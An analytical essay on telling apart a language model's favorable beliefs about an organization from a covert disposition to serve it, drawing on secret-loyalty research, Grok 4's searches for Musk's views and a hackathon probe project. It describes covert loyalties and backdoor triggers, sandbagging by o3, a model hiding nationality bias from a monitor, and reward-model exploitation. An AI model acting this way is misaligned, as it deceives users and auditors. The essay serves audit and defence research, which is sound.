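# Favorable beliefs about an entity versus a disposition to serve it in language models

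## What it means for a model to think well of an organization, and to serve it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it first on an enormous amount of writing, then more briefly to answer questions and carry out tasks. Whoever controls the later training can use it to make the model favor a company, a politician or a state. The resulting model may think well of the favored party or work for it, and it can do one without the other more easily than people tend to assume when they talk about "bias".

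Suppose a firm sells accounting software that cannot handle payroll in three countries, and a user who needs it to do so asks two models whether to buy it. One model, the admirer, rates the firm highly whenever it is asked about the firm's honesty or engineering, but tells this user to buy from a competitor. The other model, the promoter, recommends the software and does not mention the payroll problem. It would do the same even if it had a low opinion of the software. If asked whether the firm makes good products, both models say yes in much the same words.

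A model that thinks well of an organization but has no aim to serve it can still do harm, because its opinion may be wrong and users may rely on it. Better information should correct that opinion. If the model instead aims to serve the organization, better information only helps it promote the organization more effectively. Someone auditing a model before a bank or ministry adopts it needs to know which kind of model it is. The auditor also has to consider that the model may only have learned to name the organization in response to certain questions, without having any opinion of it or any aim to serve it.

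### Training a model and looking inside it

Developers call the later round of training fine-tuning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the usual version, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model until highly rated answers become more likely. A developer can also supply finished conversations for the model to imitate. Both methods change the model's weights, its lasting numerical settings, based only on outputs, without specifying which internal state should produce them. The same training set may therefore produce a model that thinks well of an organization, one that aims to promote it, or one that gives favorable answers merely out of habit.

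While a model processes a text, it computes temporary numbers called activations. At each layer of the network, every word or word-fragment has its own list of activations, often thousands long. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from one such list, *h*, by computing the score *w·h + b*, where *w* is a direction and *b* an offset. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on labelled examples, such as passages about well-run and badly run firms, and then test the probe on examples they held back. They often measure its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

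A high AUROC shows that a probe can read the information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it. To rule that out, researchers edit the activations and check the output. If they alter the numbers that seem to encode a black square and the model's next move changes accordingly, then the model was relying on those numbers.

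Steering and ablation are two simple edits to a model's activation vector *h* that use a single direction *v* of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of *v*, giving *h + αv*. Ablation removes the component of *h* along *v*, giving *h − (h·v)v*. If adding a direction for "this firm is admirable" makes the model recommend the firm more often, and ablating it stops the recommendations, then the direction plays some part in producing them.

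To test whether any of these methods works, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know. They build such models deliberately and call them model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built several that favor one politician. Researchers also need matched controls, which are entities, prompts or models that differ only in the respect being tested. *LoyalLens*, a small unreviewed software project by 2vane, reports a probe that distinguishes a loyal model from a neutral one with an AUROC of 1.00. The developer grants the objection that such a score shows only that two fine-tuned models differ, and answers it solely by pointing to the control, a neutral model whose training data differed from the loyal model's by about 120 answer tokens.

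### Secret loyalty

The promoter is more alarming if somebody built it deliberately and told nobody. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal may be an adversary state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short account of the same paper, includes the condition that someone must have caused the orientation intentionally, which matters for borderline cases. If a company writes its preferences into a public specification of the model's behavior, the loyalty is overt, and customers, the press and regulators can argue about it.

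Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty needs a particular token, password or signal from the environment, while a model with the broadest kind looks for a chance to help the principal in every interaction. *Action breadth* is the range of things the model may then do. It runs from one action fixed in advance, such as inserting a specific security flaw or printing a set phrase, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal in the circumstances.

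A loyalty that is narrow on both scales is close to what security researchers call a backdoor, in which an attacker ties a trigger to a payload. A loyalty can also be narrow on one scale and broad on the other. A password might activate a loyalty that the model then uses all its judgment to serve. Or a model might look for opportunities in every conversation but use them only to do one thing, such as promote the principal's product.

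*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) describes a backdoor as a learned reflex. A broad loyalty requires far more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, judge whether the situation offers an opening and whether taking it is prudent, and then find an action that fits. None of this requires a high opinion of the principal, and a high opinion doesn't ensure that the model will do these things. Kwon sees a large gap between a model that names the United Kingdom as its favorite country and one that covertly works out how to advance British interests.

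Still, both scales describe behavior. Lamerton and Roger also define their narrow version by behavior, as a rise in the probability of outputs that favor the principal whenever the activation condition holds. Researchers can measure that rise without taking a view on what happens inside the model.

For those who do want to look inside the model, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues propose looking for whether it gives an entity "special action-guiding status" relative to controls. Finding a representation of the principal, or of the principal's interests, is not enough, because every capable model has those. An ordinary model can give a sensible answer about what would benefit or embarrass Toyota, so something in its activations must carry that information. A probe that finds "this would help Toyota" therefore appears to have found general knowledge, and most of the other ingredients of loyalty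 on Kwon's list are also part of knowing about the world.

A loyal model would differ in how it uses that knowledge. Its estimate of Toyota's interests would influence its choices when no user had asked it to consider them, while its estimates of Honda's or Volkswagen's interests would not. The target therefore includes a comparison. Kwon and colleagues warn that loyalty may still be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of the entity. They add that a narrow loyalty may leave less to find inside the model, because it can rely on a direct statistical association between trigger and output.

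### Belief and desire

Philosophers' standard way to distinguish the admirer from the promoter is that beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires to change it. A thermometer that shows 18 degrees in a 20-degree room is wrong, but a thermostat set to 20 in an 18-degree room is making no error when it turns on the heating. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes belief as having a standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, even if holding it has advantages. (Imagining something false, such as being head chef at a French restaurant, is not a mistake.) By this standard, the admirer's view of the firm is mistaken if the firm is badly run, while the promoter's policy can fail but cannot be false.

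This leaves open how either state would show in a model's behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an answer from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desire and belief together in 1984. An agent desires P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. An agent believes P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and the rest of its beliefs were true. Each state is thus defined by the actions it produces in combination with the other.

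Suppose a model believes that a firm's software is the best on the market. If it wants to help the user, it will recommend the software unless the user needs something the software lacks. If it wants to ruin the firm, it will run a smear campaign, and a vigorous one because a good product is harder to discredit. Now suppose a model wants the firm to prosper. If it thinks highly of the software, it will compare it frankly with competing products, expecting it to come out ahead. If it thinks poorly of the software, it will praise it vaguely and change the subject. Several of these combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same recommendation, which is the main reason it is hard to infer a model's beliefs and goals from its behavior.

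Philosophers also disagree about what beliefs and desires consist of. Dispositionalists, such as Stalnaker, hold that believing or desiring something is just having a suitable pattern of dispositions across actual and possible situations. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and causal role. This disagreement affects how to interpret a probe. Dispositionalists would value it mainly because it may help predict how the model would act in untested situations, whereas representationalists would say that a probe whose finding holds up under steering and ablation has identified part of the state itself.

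All of this assumes that the concepts of belief and desire apply to language models. The main reason to doubt this is that a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see a model's answers as different means to a single end. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to models, and they end undecided. In response to the problem, they suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the varied answers. Either possibility would make it harder to audit a model for favoritism. If each conversation has its own agent, a disposition to serve the firm could be present in one conversation and absent in the next. If the model aims to please, it will praise the firm to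 any user who seems fond of it, even if it has no disposition to favor the firm itself.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different worry about whether models have beliefs. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states count as good or bad only by how much they help predict the next word, so even an accurate representation of the world would not be a belief. They argue that fine-tuning can change this if the ratings reward truthfulness, because the training then selects internal states partly for truth. Training that rewards praise of a firm, whether or not the praise is true, selects for praise instead. The resulting state might represent the firm as excellent without being a belief that the firm is excellent. Hofweber and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but it seems to follow from their premises.

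According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A high opinion of the firm might then belong to the Assistant and disappear when a user asks the model to play another character.

Interpretability researchers still use words like "believe" for models. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team that audited Claude Opus 4.6 reports cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires because they have no minds, and proposes using interpretability to help find out whether they do. An auditor can leave that question open as long as the labels pick out states with different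 effects.

### Three states that can produce the same favor

A *favorable belief* is an internal state that represents an entity as good, competent or trustworthy. It does not lead to action by itself, but it can affect how a model does other things, such as trying to give useful advice.

A *disposition to serve* an entity is a goal-like tendency to choose, across varied situations, what advances that entity's interests. The model needs at least a rough estimate of those interests, and its choices should depend on how much the entity stands to gain or lose from them.

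A *trained habit* is a learned response to certain inputs that does not depend on such an estimate. The model puts the firm first in a list because the lists in its training data did. It may do so even where the mention hurts the firm, as in a list of companies under investigation for fraud.

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* uses the word "loyalty" only for a model that promotes what a principal wants because the principal wants it. If a principal wants better treatment of animals, a model that promotes animal welfare for the animals' sake will happen to help the principal, but it is not loyal in this sense. A loyal model would presumably stop promoting animal welfare if the principal lost interest. Similarly, a model that favors open-source software will often side with an open-source foundation, but that is no evidence that it serves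 the foundation.

The essay also lists forms that a secret loyalty might take, but these do not correspond neatly to the three states. Promoting the principal's interests is a disposition to serve. "Differential sentiment", which covers thinking too highly of the principal and trusting the principal's word too much, is mostly favorable belief, and calling it a loyalty obscures the distinction between belief and service that an audit needs. "Differential corrigibility", in which the model performs much better or ignores side constraints on tasks that seem to come from the principal, is harder to classify. It could be a policy of service, but it could equally be a habit triggered by the principal's name.

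A model can have the belief, the disposition or the habit without the other two. The admirer has only the belief. A promoter with a low opinion of the firm has only the disposition, and the model that adds the firm to the fraud list has only the habit. A model can also have more than one of these. Fine-tuning on a thousand glowing reviews, for example, might leave it with both a set of stock phrases and a higher opinion of the firm. Experiments are needed to find out what such training tends to produce.

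The hardest combination to separate is a favorable belief about a firm and a disposition to serve it. The belief already justifies nearly everything the disposition would lead the model to do, so they lead to different behavior only when the facts go against the firm. Habits can also be hard to distinguish from a disposition. If they cover enough situations, they look like a disposition until the model faces a situation unlike any in its training.

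### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the chatbot Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it answered "Israel". Its reasoning trace (the notes it writes before answering) included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and a remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

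Grok's behavior varied considerably with the wording and topic of the question, and between runs of the same question. When Willison asked whom *one should* support, the model ignored the one-word limit, ran several searches and produced a long comparison with a table. In another user's run of the original question, it searched for Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes searches for Musk's position on abortion and immigration, but none when the question was about the best type of mango. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok assessed candidates in a mayoral election and noted that one man's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision", but it did not cite Musk in most of the tests.

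Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. He guessed that the model had connected the fact that xAI built it with the fact that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that when the model is asked "What do you think?", it reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. According to The Decoder, xAI also wrote that this was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

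Each of the three states could explain part of this record. If the model represented Musk as a reliable guide to hard questions, it should have consulted him just as readily about whom one should support. The comment about "Elon's vision" sounds more like service, as does xAI's phrase about aligning with the company. Yet a model disposed to advance Musk's interests would have at least as much reason to tilt its advice to users as its statements about itself, and the prompt that asked for advice produced the balanced table. A habit of searching for the owner's views whenever a prompt combines "you" with a controversial topic fits both the wording effect and the mango case.

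Alternatively, the model may have taken "you" to mean xAI and looked up the company's position, as a new employee might, without favoring the company. A second fault described in xAI's statement supports this reading. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". It repeated what it found about itself, apparently without any disposition to serve the source. Willison records that xAI responded to the surname problem by instructing the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity.

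The wording effect makes the identity reading look the most natural, but that effect rests on a handful of runs of a system that can answer the same prompt differently each time. xAI's account comes from an interested party. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* allows for something closer to real loyalty, in which training happened to reward whatever suited the chief executive and the model picked that up as a goal. Nobody would have intended that loyalty, so it would still fail the condition in Forethought's version of the definition. Telling the model that a different company had built it would be an informative experiment. If the searches moved to the new owner, the model was looking up its own supposed position. If they stayed with Musk, something in the model was attached to him in particular, but the experiment would not show whether the cause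 was belief, service or habit.

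## Choosing tests on which liking and serving give different answers

Many different pairs of belief and goal can explain the same action, which is why Grok's searches were so hard to interpret.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad: an observer who knows two of them can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. People who study animals can assume that most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so if a hungry dog walks past an unattended steak, they can infer that it probably hasn't noticed the steak. Nobody has a comparable list of what language models want, if they want anything, and a model's beliefs change with the prompt far more easily than a dog's do. An auditor who watches a model recommend a firm therefore knows only the model's action and has to guess at both its beliefs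 and its desires.

More observations narrow the choice but don't always settle it. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact of the matter about whether that person believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. An auditor can tolerate that kind of vagueness about exactly what a model believes about a firm, but not about whether the model is working for it.

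Knowing how a model was trained may not be enough to explain its behavior. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get the information past the monitor, or it may have picked up a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities, without any plan. Smith and colleagues lean toward the reflex because the training task was so narrow, but they would want to investigate before deciding.

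An experiment can distinguish between two explanations of a model's behavior only if they predict different results. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post on diagnosing misbehavior in models, discusses a case in which OpenAI's model o3 underperformed on a test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model might have wanted to be deployed, or it might have inferred that the user wanted a low score. Telling it not to underperform doesn't show which explanation is right, because the instruction could outweigh either motive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door, goes out and plays. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe something, or it might only have learned that whining opens doors. An observer can find out which by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly skeptical.

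### Six changes to one case

The table uses the example of the accounting firm with the payroll problem. It gives the predictions for a model that has only one of the three states and is otherwise disposed to give its user good advice.

| Change to the case | Favorable belief | Disposition to serve | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gains more from the sale | No change | More favor | No change |
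| The model can help the firm in an unfamiliar way | Favor only if the firm's quality matters to the task | Favor | No favor |
| The firm benefits from criticism or silence | Praise | Criticism or silence | Praise |
| The model learns that the firm does harm | Favor falls | Favor persists | Favor persists |
| Helping the firm costs the user more | Favor stops when the user would lose by it | Favor persists up to some cost | Favor persists |
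| An equally good firm takes its place | Equal favor for the new firm | No favor for the new firm | Depends on whether the cue was the name or the question |

The auditor might vary the firm's stake by telling the model in one version that the firm will gain a single subscription, and in another that the contract will save it from bankruptcy, while keeping the product, the price and the user's needs the same. *Why Did My Model Do That?* contains an experiment of this kind, in which a model handling an email about a company's funding sometimes disclosed misconduct to the recipient. It did so in 29 percent of runs when the recipient was a reporter, 23 percent when it was a regulator, and more often when the recipient had money at risk. A model moved purely by ethics should have disclosed at more even rates, so the recipient's financial stake probably mattered. Asking the model would not have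 shown this clearly, because it endorsed many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect on its behavior, although ethics was not the motive it cited most.

An unfamiliar way to help should be remote from anything in the training data. For instance, the model might be choosing a file format for a technical standard, and one of two equally good formats might happen to be the only one the firm supports. A high opinion of the firm gives no reason to prefer that format. Anthropic used the same logic in replicating an experiment on a model with a hidden objective. The researchers trained the model to exploit known biases of a reward model, the automated system that rates answers during training, and held some of the biases back. They then tested five of the 46 biases used in training and five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. Exploitation rose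 on both sets. A habit tied to the trained biases would not predict a rise on the others. (A model that fails such a test may still have the goal, if it didn't notice the opportunity.)

Most favoritism tests measure praise, which is a mistake because praise is the one form of help that all three states produce. Suppose the firm faces a monopoly charge and would benefit from looking like one struggling vendor among many. If a regulator asks the model to describe the market, the admirer from the previous section will explain how good and how dominant the firm is, and a model with a habit of praise will do something similar. A model that serves the firm will play down its strength. Similarly, if the firm has had a security breach that newspapers have not yet reported, and any mention of the firm would draw attention to it, a model that serves the firm will avoid mentioning it, while the other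 two will still praise it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used a test in which no answer praises anyone. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that an estimate above some threshold would send money to a good cause. In the mirrored prompt, an estimate below the threshold would send the money. Comparing the two versions cancels out any general tendency to guess high. An auditor could replace the good cause with the suspected principal.

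Credible news that the firm does harm, such as a report that it forged its security certificates, should make a model that only likes the firm recommend its software less. A model that serves the firm may condemn the forgery and still give a reason to recommend the software. The test should therefore measure what the model chooses or recommends after it is given the news, not how it describes the firm.

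Making the recommendation worse for the user quickly separates an opinion from service or habit, since an honest adviser has no reason to recommend software that can't run the user's payroll. It separates service from habit less well, because both could stop at about the same point. A model that serves the firm should stop recommending its software eventually, if only because an obviously terrible recommendation would damage the firm's reputation, whereas a habit should persist until the prompt no longer resembles the training examples.

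A matched control entity is hard to find because a real competitor differs from the firm in size, fame, country and many other ways that the model learned about in pretraining. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, dealt with part of this problem on deployed models by comparing each company's models with other companies' models on the same bad news. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends comparing any asymmetry with the ordinary random variation in a model's attitudes toward entities. This requires many control firms, because even a model that nobody has tampered with will treat some firms better than their nearest rivals.

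If an auditor can run only two of the six tests, the best pair is probably the case that calls for criticism and the news of harm. A model disposed to serve the firm should criticize it when criticism helps it, and should keep favoring it after the news of harm. A model that only believes good things about the firm should praise it in the first test and favor it less in the second. A model acting from habit should praise it in the first and show no change in the second. Results will be less clear for models with more than one of these states, and a broad enough habit can produce almost any pattern.

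### Turning the stake into a slope

With several levels of stake, the auditor can fit a line to the model's answers. 2vane does this in LoyalLens with a method named the Principal Exchange Rate. The model faces a series of two-way decisions in which one option favors the principal, and the regression is

y = α + β·m + γ·c.

The outcome *y* is a "favouring margin" in log-probabilities, presumably the log-probability of the favoring answer minus that of the other answer. A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1.2 means odds of about 3.3 to 1 for the principal. The intercept α is the margin when the other terms are zero, and 2vane interprets it as valence, or general liking. The slope β is the increase in the margin for each additional unit of *m*, which must be the stake, since 2vane describes β as "stake-sensitivity".

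2vane does not define *c* in the project's public README. The method is named for an exchange rate, which relates two quantities, so *c* may be the harm to the user. In that case, γ should be negative, and −β/γ is the amount of harm to the user that cancels one unit of benefit to the principal. With β = 0.8 and γ = −0.4, for example, the model would accept two units of harm to the user for each unit of gain to the firm. But *c* could instead be a nuisance variable, such as the order of the options, and then γ would be of no particular interest.

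A test of this kind should include the cost to the user. Larger sales tend to cost users more, so cost and stake easily rise together. If they rise by equal amounts, a model with β = 0.8 and γ = −0.8 will give the same margin at every stake and look indifferent. No statistical method can recover the two coefficients from such data, so the auditor has to write some cases in which the firm gains a lot at little cost to the user and others in which it gains little at a high cost.

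An invented example shows what the slope adds. Two models face decisions with stakes of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the user loses nothing in any of them.

| Stake *m* | Model A's margin | Model B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fit gives α = 1.2 and β = 0 for model A, and α = 0 and β = 0.8 for model B. An audit that reports only average favoritism would give them the same score. Counting recommendations would hardly help, since at these margins model A chooses the firm about 77 percent of the time and model B about 73 percent. But model B is neutral when the firm has nothing to gain and prefers the firm by odds of 11 to 1 at the highest stake.

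The intercept means "favor without a stake" only if the principal really gains nothing at *m* = 0. If the auditor recoded the same four stakes as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, both models would have an intercept of 1.2, even though neither model had changed. It also helps to include truly negative stakes, where choosing the firm's product would hurt the firm (perhaps because the customer is certain to sue). If their patterns continued, at a stake of −2 model A would still have a margin of 1.2, while model B would have a margin of −1.6.

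But α doesn't necessarily measure liking. Model A might favor the firm by 1.2 at every stake because it thinks highly of the firm, or because it habitually chooses the firm's name whenever it appears. The regression can distinguish constant favor from favor that grows with the stake. To find out whether constant favor comes from an opinion or a habit, the auditor still has to change the model's opinion or how much the user loses when the model favors the firm.

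### Why a positive slope is not proof of service

Suppose the firm gives its profits to malaria clinics, and a model has learned this. If the model has the goal of improving the world, it has more reason to favor the firm when more money is at stake. Its margin will rise with *m* even though it has no attachment to the firm and would switch to a better charity if one appeared. In the previous section's terms, this model has a favorable belief and a general goal, which together resemble a disposition to serve.

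A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let *s* be the part of the slope that comes from serving the firm as such. Let *g* be how good the model thinks the firm's success would be, negative if bad, and let *k* be how much weight it puts on good outcomes. In the simplest case

β = s + k·g.

Model B's slope of 0.8 could come entirely from *s*, entirely from *k·g* or from any mixture of the two. Testing more stakes of the same kind would not separate them, because both multiply *m* in the same way.

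Changing the model's belief about the firm helps separate service from the wish for good outcomes. Suppose a credible investigation finds that the clinics sell counterfeit drugs, so the firm's profits do harm. If the slope came only from service, it should stay at 0.8. If it came only from the wish for good outcomes, it should fall to zero if the model now sees the firm's success as neutral, and below zero if the model sees that success as harmful. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would suggest a mixture. If the news had exactly reversed *g*, then *s* would be the average of the two slopes, 0.5, and *k·g* would originally have been 0.3. Real news won't reverse an opinion so exactly, so the direction of the change is more reliable than these estimates.

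The weak point is getting the model to believe the news. A prompt can change a model's beliefs, but it can also start a role-play, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then had difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. By contrast, several models found many of the scenarios in MASK, a test of honesty, implausible as real system prompts. In one, where the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, Gemini answered the President in character, with stage directions. After scenarios like these, telling the models "You can stop roleplaying now" and asking them to describe themselves almost always brought back their ordinary identities.

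A report of forged certificates is more believable than one of a vault under the White House, but the auditor should still check that the model believes it. Asking the model directly is not enough, because a model that serves the firm may answer falsely to protect it. It is better to ask a question that the firm would want answered accurately. For example, the firm's security chief could ask in confidence whether the company will pass next month's inspection. If the model's forecast is worse after it reads the report, it probably believes the report.

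Added text can also change a model's choice without giving it a reason to. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning about which action to take and added one sentence. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases. Models were harder to sway when they were already confident. A belief-reversal test therefore needs a third version, in which the model reads an equally long report on something irrelevant, such as the firm's new offices. It should also include decisions on which the model is fairly undecided, because the news may not change a choice the model is already confident in. Some models may become cautious at any mention of fraud, so the test should also make the same accusation against a control firm.

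When the suspected principal is the model's own developer, the auditor should also keep the model's stated identity fixed and change only the news about the developer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models told they had a different identity switched to preferring the company behind that identity. If a damaging report about the developer also leads the model to doubt who built it, the model might favor the developer less for a reason unrelated to its opinion of the developer.

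### Why a flat slope is not proof of indifference

If an auditor multiplies a firm's profit by sixty and a model's answers barely change, the auditor has not learned much about the model's loyalty, because the model may respond weakly to the size of any amount. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers asked models how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. For all nine models that had gone through later training, the ratings flattened strongly as the amounts grew, with fitted exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.03, the upper limit for gpt-4o-mini, sixty times as much money raises the rating by only about 13 percent. The models rated how each outcome would feel in isolation, so the results may not carry over to advice given to customers.

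Other models may respond to whether there is a stake but not to its size. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) describes simulations in which models read negative reports about a potential partner. Most of the models tested responded to the number of reports, but one responded only to whether there were any. A loyal model that responded to stakes in this way would favor its principal equally at stakes of 1, 2 and 3, and its behavior would change only between 0 and 1.

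The language of the test can matter too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that sensitivity to payoff size in cooperation games depended on both the model and the prompt language, and four of five models were most sensitive in English. Averaging over models hid much of the effect because their responses partly canceled out. Researchers should therefore fit slopes for each model and language separately before pooling them.

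The auditor can address some of these problems fairly easily by openly instructing the same model to act for the firm and then rerunning the same decisions. If the slope stays flat under that instruction, the test cannot detect service in this model, so the original flat slope is not evidence for or against a disposition to serve. If the slope rises, the model can respond to the stakes, and the original flat slope is evidence against such a disposition.

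If a model did not serve the entity in such a test, that would not be conclusive evidence that it lacks loyalty, because a sophisticated loyal model might hold back when the stakes are high and people are watching. Similarly, Betley and colleagues point out that a model that shows no bias between two outcomes may be keeping its values out of its answers, or may not value one outcome more than the other.

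### What LoyalLens found

LoyalLens is an unreviewed hackathon project by 2vane. It apparently came out of Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (July 24–26, 2026), a weekend sprint, although the README mentions only "the sprint". 2vane built pairs of models trained on the same prompts and decisions. One model's training answers favor a fictional principal, and the other's are neutral. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the roughly 120 answer tokens (words or word fragments) that differ.

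In 2vane, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.00 even on unrelated prompts that never mentioned the principal. The direction that worked for one principal did not work for another, so 2vane claims only to detect loyalties one principal at a time. In the regression, the loyal model favored its principal but did not favor it more as the stake rose, a pattern 2vane calls "valence-not-reason". The perfect AUROC and the insensitivity to stakes appeared on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

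2vane has some sensible safeguards. It compares the loyal model's coefficients with the control's, which removes any favor or slope that both models share. Permutation tests shuffle the labels to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. Bootstrap intervals show how much the estimates vary when the data are resampled. But the README gives no values for α or β and refers readers to a longer report in the repository for the full results.

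A probe could reach a perfect AUROC here without finding anything about loyalty. Its task is to tell which of two models produced a set of activations on the same prompt, and it could do this if fine-tuning had shifted all of one model's activations slightly in some direction. Fine-tuning can cause such shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow topic and finds that their activations on the first few tokens of random text differ in ways that reveal the topic. Adding those differences to a model's activations made it write text resembling the training data.

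2vane's appeal to the matched training data is a good argument about what caused the separation, but it doesn't show what changed in the model. The 120 tokens might have given the model a higher opinion of the principal, a policy of serving it or a habit of choosing its name, and a probe could separate the models perfectly in any of these cases. The failure to transfer between principals is evidence against a general mechanism for loyalty, but it doesn't distinguish a loyalty stored separately for each principal from an accidental trace of a particular training run.

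The models' insensitivity to stakes bears more directly on the question, and it counts somewhat against a disposition to serve. But models with 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters are very small and may have been unable to follow the stakes. The training may also have made this insensitivity likely. If the loyal answers the models were trained on favored the principal whether it stood to gain a little or a lot, the training would not have taught them to treat those cases differently. The result would then fit a trained habit at least as well as it fits liking.

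2vane also contrasts the AUROC of 1.00 with the zero detection rate that Lamerton and Roger reported for some audits based only on a model's outputs. The two figures come from different tasks. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to find a loyalty in a suspect model, whereas 2vane's probe was given labelled activations from the loyal model and from its neutral twin. Someone auditing a commercial model will rarely have such a twin.

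A third model would make the experiment much more informative. 2vane could create it by changing a similar number of answer tokens for a reason unrelated to loyalty, such as making the model always pick the option listed first. If a probe also separated that model from the neutral one with an AUROC of 1.00 on unrelated prompts, the perfect score would indicate fine-tuning in general rather than loyalty.

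## What fine-tuning for favoritism is likely to install

The training answers behind LoyalLens are compatible with all three states, and the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes explains why. When a developer trains a model to imitate finished answers, an algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where *xᵢ* is a prompt, *yᵢ* is the answer supplied for it, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that answer. If an admirer, a promoter and a model with a habit of praise all give the training answers the same probability, they all have the same loss.

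Fine-tuning changes an existing model in small steps, so it probably tends toward whichever state takes the least change to reach. An auditor who knows something about the original model and the training examples can reasonably guess which state that was.

### What makes one state easier to reach than another

A capable model already has some opinion of Toyota and fairly accurate beliefs about what would help it. Training that rewards favoring Toyota can make that opinion more favorable, or make the model's choices depend on what would help Toyota. If a firm was absent from the model's earlier training data, the model has neither the opinion nor the beliefs, and the smallest change is to tie a response to the firm's name. 2vane's principal was fictional, which is one more reason to suspect that the training there produced this kind of habit.

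The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also determine what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. So an auditor who has only the fine-tuning examples may be missing the documents that determined how the model generalized from them.

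Variety in the training examples is also evidence that the model learned more than a habit. If every example answers a shopping question with the firm's name, a habit is enough. If the examples also include emails, computer code and legal summaries, the model would need a separate habit for each, and a single rule that covers them all starts to look simpler. That rule could be "this firm is excellent" or "do what helps this firm", so variety gives little reason to think the model learned to serve the firm rather than to believe good things about it.

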